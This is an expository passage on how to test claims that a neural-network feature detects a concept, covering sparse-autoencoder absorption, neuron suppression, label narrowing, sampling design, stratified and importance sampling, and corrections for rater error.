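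A penalty on the number of active features can have the opposite result, in which the specific features disappear. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when one shared "fruit" direction is cheaper than separate features for apples, bananas and pears. If *k* of the specific concepts are present, *α* measures how far each one differs from the shared direction, and each active feature costs *λ*, the shared direction is cheaper when

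$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is 2*α*² when two concepts are present and falls towards *α*² as *k* grows. Zhang calls this absorption too, although here the general feature remains.

In real language models, Chanin and colleagues found general features with gaps in every autoencoder they tested. The gaps were more common in wide autoencoders with few active features, so absorption may account for part of the decline in sensitivity with width. Absorption can also be partial, and Karvonen and colleagues often saw the general feature fire weakly while a specific one made up the difference. In these cases, whether the input counts as a hit or a miss can depend on the threshold.

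In a later study, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 autoencoders on about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they chose the most selective feature among those that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens these features missed. Many of the other missed tokens were non-English words whose first letter the language model itself encodes weakly, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber".

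Zhang and colleagues also found that the features that take over are not special cases of the general one. In one autoencoder, the feature for S missed 682 test tokens, and another feature took over on 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. All 7,067 features that took over from a letter's feature also fired outside that feature's range. A researcher who listed the natural subdivisions of a concept and tested each one could easily miss gaps like these.

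Some newer designs try to close the gaps. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy in which a general feature has to fire whenever one of its specific features does. This condition doesn't guarantee a real hierarchy, because a general feature may fire weakly on something unrelated, which makes the feature for that unrelated thing look like a special case. Changing the training target doesn't seem to help. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested *transcoders*, which predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding its activations, and found about as much absorption as in sparse autoencoders, though the measurements were noisy.

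### Concepts that silence a feature

Many autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features, *K*, to be active at once, so a feature can be silent because others score higher. With *K* set to 20, Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a letter's feature was silent while a more specific one fired. The letter's feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, so it would have fired without the limit.

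Neurons in the original network can also be silent because of what else an input contains. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This takes only two connections, a positive one from whatever makes the neuron fire and a negative one from a neuron that detects the concept.

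They tested for this in three image classifiers. For each neuron or channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

| Image classifier | No patch | Random patch | One of the most activating patches | One of the least activating patches |
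|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect, so covering a corner or adding an unnatural edge can't explain the large drops in the last column. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a channel that responded to a similar breed. Leonberger features, for instance, suppressed a Border Collie channel. A photograph of both dogs could then be a missed case for "Border Collie".

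The top examples can't reveal the suppressing concept, because images that contain it activate the neuron too weakly to be included. A researcher can find it by searching for the inputs with the lowest activation, but only by using values recorded before the network sets negative activations to zero. After that step, inputs that suppress the neuron and inputs that simply don't activate it can both have a value of zero.

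The experiment shows that suppression is possible, but not how often it causes misses on ordinary images. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their strong effect, and a lowered activation may still be above the threshold. They also tested only image models. If a Korean-text feature could be suppressed in this way, it might fire on every purely Korean page but not on Korean pages that quote some Japanese. Its coverage rate on a test set of purely Korean pages would then be perfect.

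### Narrowing the concept after a miss

A researcher who finds that the Korean-text feature is silent on two poems can give up the coverage claim or change the label to "Korean prose". Under the new label, the feature's silence on the poems is correct, so the poems seem to count as evidence for the claim instead of against it.

This can be a good revision. A reader can recognise Korean prose without running the network, and the new label adds a risky prediction that the feature will be silent on other Korean poems. The two original poems can't test this. If they had been recipes, the researcher would have proposed "Korean text other than recipes", and that label would have fitted just as well.

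A few new poems can be enough to decide between the revised claim and a rival claim, such as that the feature misses a random 10% of Korean text, whatever the genre. Silence on a new poem is certain if the revised claim is true and has a probability of 10% if the rival is true, so each silent poem favours the revised claim by 10 to 1, and two favour it by 100 to 1. If the feature fires on a new poem, the revised claim is false. New prose is a much weaker test, since each firing favours the revised claim by only 1.11 to 1.

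Narrowing a label to raise the coverage rate can also lower the exclusivity rate. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 Korean inputs are poems, and the feature misses 50 poems and 50 pieces of prose. Changing the label to "Korean prose" raises the coverage rate from 90% to about 95%. But the feature fires on the other 30 poems, and these firings are now false alarms, so the exclusivity rate falls from 100% to about 97%. A researcher who reports only the new coverage rate hides this drop.

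The revised label can't be tested if the only way to tell whether an input fits it is to see whether the feature fires. "Korean text of the kind this feature responds to" has a coverage rate of 100%, and so does a similar label for any other feature. It is like saying that all true ravens are black, so a white one can't be a true raven. No observation could count against such a claim, so none can support it.

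Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs on which a neuron fires as a concept in its own right. This helps them measure how far the network's categories differ from ours. But it makes "this neuron detects its own concept" true by definition, so the informative question is whether that set matches one people can describe independently.

Lists of exceptions fall in between. "Starts with S, except for the word 'short'" is a testable claim, and absorption gives a reason to expect the exception. But in one of the widest autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues tested, for a typical letter, about 79 other features took over from the letter's feature. A label that listed every resulting gap would be accurate for the words already checked, but would do little to predict whether the feature fires on the next word. A short exception with a known cause, such as "except in Indonesian verbs", is more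 useful because it applies to words that nobody has tested yet.

### Why generated inputs favour narrow labels

Some researchers compare labels by prompting a generative model for inputs that fit each one and counting how many make the feature fire. This measures only coverage, and narrowing a label to the cases where the feature fires most reliably can always improve its coverage.

Suppose the Korean-text feature fires on every Korean headline, and headlines make up a tenth of Korean text. The table shows how three labels would do if the generated texts were a fair sample of what each label describes. The texts for the last label are split evenly between the two languages.

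| Label | Generated texts on which the feature fires | Exclusivity rate on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Korean headlines | 100% | 11% |
| Korean | 90% | 100% |
| Korean or Japanese | 45% | 100% |

The test correctly gives a lower score to the label that is too broad, but it ranks "Korean headlines" first even though 89% of the feature's firings are on something else. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a set of generated inputs has incomplete labels. It contains examples made for "headlines", but nobody has checked whether all the other inputs on which the feature fires are headlines too. Scores based only on generated inputs therefore fail their missing-labels test.

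Generated texts also tend to be less varied than real ones. Tian and colleagues looked for identical wording leading up to the tokens that should make the feature fire. Pairs of generated texts shared at least two tokens there 28% of the time, compared with 18% for pairs of real examples. They also instructed the model not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lacked. This was reasonable for their purpose, but if a feature's 15 examples are all headlines, the method tests the feature only on headlines and can't show that it misses poems.

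*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for labelling neurons in image classifiers. The method selects neurons whose strongest activations stand out clearly from their typical ones, groups each neuron's top 20 images by appearance, and uses an image-and-text model to propose concepts for each group. Finally, it tests each concept by generating images of it and counting how many push the neuron's activation above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary images exceed.

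For one neuron, the top images suggested both a curly, dense coat and small, round whiskers. The neuron passed the threshold on 98% of the generated images of curly coats but only 26% of the generated images of whiskers. This step is valuable because it can reject a concept that looked convincing in the top examples. It tests coverage at a high threshold, so it can't show that the neuron responds only to curly coats. A neuron that responded to any kind of fur could also score 98%. Whiskers may still be relevant, since 26% is far above the 1% for ordinary images.

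The verification step also raises the method's headline result. Ji and colleagues discard every concept whose rate is below the average and then recalculate the average from the remaining concepts, which is bound to increase it. On ResNet-50 the final figure was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. Without the verification step their method reached 73%, which is the fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's. A concept can survive the first round partly by luck, so testing how reliable the surviving labels are would require generating new images for them.

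## Designing the sample of test inputs

Testing the Korean-text feature requires both Korean and other text, because missed cases occur only in Korean text and false alarms only in other text. Researchers need to combine the results carefully, because the false-alarm rate on a hundred deliberately chosen Japanese pages is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary text.

### What to settle before looking

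The researcher first writes down what counts as the concept and what activation level counts as firing. For Korean text, they have to decide whether to include Korean written in Latin letters, or an English page that quotes one Korean word. If they decide after seeing the results, they can redefine the concept to exclude inputs the feature missed, and then count its failure to fire on them as correct.

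They also name the population, the body of text that the rates will describe. The exclusivity rate and the overall false-alarm rate both depend on how much Korean and Japanese that text contains. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and a collection of computer code, and found that a feature's score on one was a poor guide to its score on another. A feature may behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles, but agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

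Technical settings belong on the list too. Many language models expect a special marker at the start of every text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations that Neuronpedia had published for 50 features. The median correlation between the new and published values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

Finally, the researcher names the rival claims and sets a pass mark, such as an exclusivity rate of at least 80%. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives "this MLP feature fires on noun-adjective sequences" as an example of a claim that readers can't verify, because they can't tell a real finding from a story fitted to noise. Setting the pass mark in advance prevents the researcher from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

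The test texts must also be separate from the texts that suggested the label, as Oikarinen and colleagues advise in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The two sets can easily overlap by accident. Chen found that delphi, EleutherAI's scoring tool, used the same random seed to pick both sets, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had already gone to the model that wrote the explanation. Delisle and Tan avoided this problem by taking the two sets from different articles.

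### Four samples

Each sample has its own job.

| Sample | Where it comes from | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | A random draw from all inputs that make the feature fire | Exclusivity rate | Missed cases |
| Concept inputs | A source that doesn't depend on the feature | Coverage rate | False alarms |
| Near misses | Text on which a named rival predicts firing | How often the feature fires on that kind of text | Rivals that nobody named |
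| Random silent inputs | A random draw from all inputs on which the feature is silent | Whether the label also fits a lot of text on which the feature is silent | Rare missed cases |

Running the network on a large random body of text gives the first and last samples, as well as the total number of firings, which is useful later.

The sampled firings should cover the whole range of activation, since the strongest ones are often untypical. Delisle and Tan split each feature's nonzero activations into quartiles and drew examples from all four. Paulo and Belrose used deciles. Because each quartile holds a quarter of the firings, drawing equally from all four represents them in proportion. Drawing equally from bands of equal width, such as activations from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, would not. If 90% of the firings were in the lower band, the strong firings would make up half the sample despite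 being only 10% of the total.

A program that recognises Korean script can find Korean inputs in the population, but a researcher studying "harmful request" may have to collect examples elsewhere or generate them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs only for the coverage rate and measuring the exclusivity rate on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit of GPT-4's explanations.

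The random silent inputs are the least informative part of the sample. If a researcher reads 300 of them and finds no Korean, they can conclude only that less than 1% of silent inputs are Korean, by the rule of three. A million silent inputs could still include almost 10,000 missed cases. However, dozens of the 300 might fit a label such as "text that isn't in English", which would immediately show that the label is too broad.

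### Making the samples look alike

When a language model judges the inputs, how they are cut and marked can reveal the answer. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. In a fuzzing test, the model judges whether the explanation fits the marked tokens. The passages on which a feature fired were 17 tokens long, and 91% of them had the strongest activation exactly in the middle.

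The middle token was therefore nearly always marked in firing passages and almost never in silent ones. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked and never uses the explanation. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838. A rule that used only the number of marks reached 0.969. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

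This doesn't show that the language models were exploiting the pattern. In the few passages where the mark's position pointed to the wrong answer, the models mostly didn't follow it. Chen also didn't find that the pattern changed which features scored best, though the test covered only 49 features and one judge. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that never uses the explanation gets 0.98.

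Chen recommends cutting every passage at a random point, so that the feature can fire anywhere in it. Passages where the feature doesn't fire should have marks in the same numbers and positions as passages where it does. Researchers should also report the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and the score when explanations are shuffled so that each is paired with the wrong feature. On randomly cut passages, the predictions of Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations. With shuffled explanations, the average correlation was 0.01, so most of the original score came from the explanations.

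### Weighting each group by its size

Suppose a researcher tests the feature on 100 Japanese inputs and 300 other non-Korean inputs. It fires on 10 of the Japanese inputs and none of the others. Pooling the counts gives 10 firings in 400 inputs, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. However, Japanese text makes up a quarter of this sample but only one in 1,000 of the non-Korean inputs in the population.

*Stratified estimation* corrects for this. The researcher calculates a rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of the population:

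$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \sum_h W_h \, \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is group *h*'s share of all non-Korean inputs, $n_h$ is the number of inputs tested from that group, and $k_h$ is the number that made the feature fire. The groups must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole population. In this case,

$$0.001 \times \frac{10}{100} + 0.999 \times \frac{0}{300} = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. The pooled figure was 250 times too high. If the coverage rate is 90% and one input in 1,000 is Korean, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means that 90% of the feature's firings are on Korean text. A rate of 2.5% would mean that fewer than 4% are.

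The estimate of 0.01% is still very uncertain, and the usual formula for its standard error hides this:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2 \, \frac{p_h (1 - p_h)}{n_h}}, \qquad p_h = \frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

The formula gives 0.003%, which suggests a range of about 0.004% to 0.016%. But it assigns no uncertainty to the other 300 inputs, because none of them made the feature fire. By the rule of three, the rate among inputs of that kind could still be up to 1%. Such inputs make up nearly the whole population, so the overall false-alarm rate could also be as high as 1%, and the exclusivity rate as low as 8%.

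Testing more Japanese pages wouldn't help with this, since the doubt is about the other inputs. The total number of firings is much more useful. Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 inputs out of a million, and someone reads a random sample of 100 of those and finds that 90 are Korean and 10 are Japanese. The exclusivity rate is then about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%. That implies about 100 false alarms in the million inputs, with a range of 50 to 180, or a false-alarm rate between 0.005% and 0.018%. This is far more precise than the result from the 400 chosen inputs, and it requires reading only a quarter as many inputs.

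The Japanese pages are valuable because they show that the feature fires on about 10% of Japanese text, a rate that can be applied to a new population. Suppose a company uses the model in Japan, where one in ten of the non-Korean inputs is Japanese and Korean is as rare as before. Even if the feature fires only on Korean and Japanese, its false-alarm rate there would be about 1%, and only about 8% of its firings would be on Korean. A reader could not predict this from the original exclusivity rate of 90%.

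The same weighting applies to coverage. Suppose 8% of Korean inputs are poems, and a researcher who suspects the feature misses some poems tests 50 poems and 50 prose texts. The feature fires on 19 of the poems and 47 of the prose texts. The pooled coverage rate is 66%, but the weighted rate is 0.08 × 38% + 0.92 × 94%, or about 90%. Ward recommends concentrating on the groups where an exception is most likely, and weighting lets a researcher do that without distorting the overall rate.

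### Giving every input its own chance

*Importance sampling* extends this idea from groups to single inputs. The researcher gives each input its own probability of selection and later corrects for it. Oikarinen and colleagues used this method in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of a concept.

In their image data, a typical class appears in about one image in 1,000. A random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none of them. The concept then seems never to occur, and the correlation is undefined.

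The correlation is an average over all images of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$. Here $\bar a_i$ is the activation on image *i*, and $\bar c_i$ is 1 or 0 for whether the image contains the concept. Both are measured in standard deviations from their average. The most efficient design picks each image with a chance proportional to the size of this product. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the raters have seen the image, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. Their rule was

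$$q_i \propto \left| \bar a_i \, \bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}} + 0.001 \right|,$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of drawing image *i*. The small constant is there to keep every image in the running. To correct for the uneven chances, each rated image counts with a weight of $p_i/q_i$, where $p_i$ is its chance in a uniform draw. If the rule makes an image 1,000 times as likely to appear, it counts for a thousandth as much.

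Suppose, as an idealised case, that a concept occurs in one input in 1,000 and the feature fires on exactly those inputs. The product $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ is 999 for each hit and 0.001 for each correct silence. Correct silences make up 99.9% of the inputs but contribute 0.1% of the correlation. With the constant added, the rule is about 500,000 times as likely to pick a given hit as a given correct silence.

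Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier. First, they simulated a study using the labels that come with the images. Then they paid raters to label 300 images for each of five neurons, and repeatedly drew smaller sets of ratings to see how far the estimated correlation was from the true one. In both tests, importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images. Drawing images by activation alone, without SigLIP, saved fewer images but still clearly beat uniform sampling. Activation-only sampling is therefore useful for concepts that models like SigLIP can't recognise.

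SigLIP can easily identify the lizards and other clear concepts in this test, so the saving may be smaller for a vague concept. The rule is also designed for estimating the correlation, and it's a poor way to look for cases the feature misses. Suppose the feature doesn't activate on a Korean poem. Even if the low-compute model recognises the poem as Korean, the poem's product has a magnitude of only about 1, so the rule is about 1,000 times less likely to pick it than a hit. If the model also fails to recognise it, the poem is as unlikely to be picked as an unrelated text such as a cake recipe. A researcher who wants the coverage rate still needs a separate sample of inputs that contain the concept.

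If such a poem did appear, it would have an enormous weight. In the idealised case, a hit has a weight of about 0.001 and a silent input about 500. One silent input would therefore outweigh all the others in a sample of 90. The *effective sample size* gives a warning when this happens:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of inputs when all the weights $w_i$ are the same. With 89 hits and one silent input, it is about 1.

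*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Pinterest uses every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model, and no item's chance is zero. The risk score is never used as a label. A less accurate score usually widens the confidence interval instead of biasing the estimate. Dobi and colleagues monitor the effective sample size and advise oversampling only as much as needed to find enough violations.

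### When the raters are wrong

The calculations so far assume that raters can always tell whether an input contains the concept. But if a rater with the 13% error rate from the crowd-sourcing study reads 1,000 random inputs, one of which is Korean, the rater will wrongly mark about 130 of the others as Korean, so an input marked as Korean has less than a 1% chance of being Korean.

Dobi and colleagues calculate that even a much better rater, who wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless content, would produce about as many false detections as true ones if violations occur in 0.1% of views.

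Oikarinen and colleagues combine several ratings of one input with Bayes' theorem. If each rater is wrong 13% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}.$$

Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the input contains the concept by about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The result depends heavily on the starting probability.

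| Ratings | Random input, starting at 0.1% | Likely input, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.7% | 87% |
| Two yes, one no | 0.7% | 87% |
| Two yes | 4% | 98% |
| Three yes | 23% | 99.7% |

A majority vote would mark the input as containing the concept in all eight cases. The Bayesian method keeps the probability, so a doubtful input counts only in part. Oikarinen and colleagues tried using the same starting probability for every image and using SigLIP's estimate for each one. With SigLIP's estimates, they needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together with the 30-fold reduction from importance sampling, this gives the 150-fold reduction in cost. They settled on 90 images and two raters per label, which cost $0.72 and gave an expected error of about 12% in the correlation.

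Using SigLIP twice can compound its errors. If it misclassifies newts as lizards, the sample will contain more newts, and the results will then favour raters who make the same mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also report results with the same starting probability for every image, so that readers can see what the raters alone would have concluded.

When only the overall rate matters, there is a simpler correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let *r* be the share of concept inputs that a rater marks correctly, and *f* the share of other inputs that the rater marks by mistake. Then

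$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{marked share} - f}{r - f}.$$

This correction can't make the estimate from random inputs reliable. Suppose the rater marks 131 of 1,000 inputs. With *r* at 87% and *f* at 13%, the corrected share is 0.14%, close to the true 0.1%. But chance variation alone gives an interval from zero to about 3%. The estimate is also so sensitive to *f* that it would roughly double if *f* were actually 12.9%.

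The correction works much better on firings, where the concept is common. If raters mark 240 of 300 firings as Korean, the uncorrected exclusivity rate is 80% and the corrected rate is 91%. The correction requires estimates of *r* and *f*, which come from comparing the raters' labels with reliable answers, and the interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that does this for language models acting as judges, and it works equally well for people. If the comparison used 100 Korean and 100 non-Korean inputs, the interval for the corrected rate runs from about 81% to 100%.

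Most of the uncertainty from the check comes from *r*, because most of the firings are Korean, so checking more Korean inputs would narrow the interval more than checking more of the others. Lee and colleagues propose a small trial, with about ten inputs of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest. No division helps much if the judge is poor, because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the correction becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close together. For a judge who is wrong 40% of the time on each kind of input, they differ by only 20 points, compared with 74 points for the raters here.

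Error rates can also vary from one sample to another. A judge who never mistakes a cake recipe for Korean may often mistake Japanese for Korean. If the researcher measures *f* on recipes and applies it to near misses, the correction will be too small. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by checking a random part of the sample they use for the estimate. When a result looks suspicious, they also send experts the items that influence it most. For a feature, these items would usually be the apparent false alarms.

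### What to report

A single score can't show which half of a detector claim failed, or why. A report on the Korean-text feature could instead give the following, with every label checked by someone who reads both Korean and Japanese.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Population | One million inputs from a named collection of web text |
| Threshold | Activation above zero |
| Firings | 1,000 inputs |
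| Exclusivity rate | 90% (82% to 95%), from 100 random firings |
| Coverage rate | 90% (85% to 94%), from 200 random Korean inputs found by script |
| Rival: also fires on Japanese | Fired on 10 of 100 pages (5% to 18%) |
| Rival: also fires on Chinese | Fired on 0 of 100 pages (below 3%) |
| Rival: fires on Korea as a topic | Fired on 0 of 100 English articles about Korea (below 3%) |
| Not tested | Korean in Latin letters, and Korean mixed with other languages |

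Readers can then see that the feature detects most Korean text, that its known false alarms are Japanese, and that nobody has checked how it handles romanised Korean. They can also recalculate the rates for a population they choose. A researcher who used importance sampling would also report the selection rule and the effective sample size. If the raters were less reliable, the report would also need their error rates and the results before and after correction.

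Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist for automated scores covers some of the same points. It includes the body of text, the way of choosing examples, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. They recommend repeating the random draw because it takes little extra work and their own scores changed so much from one draw to the next. For Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The average over all features hardly changed between draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Anyone who chooses a feature for its high score should therefore retest it on new inputs before relying on its label.
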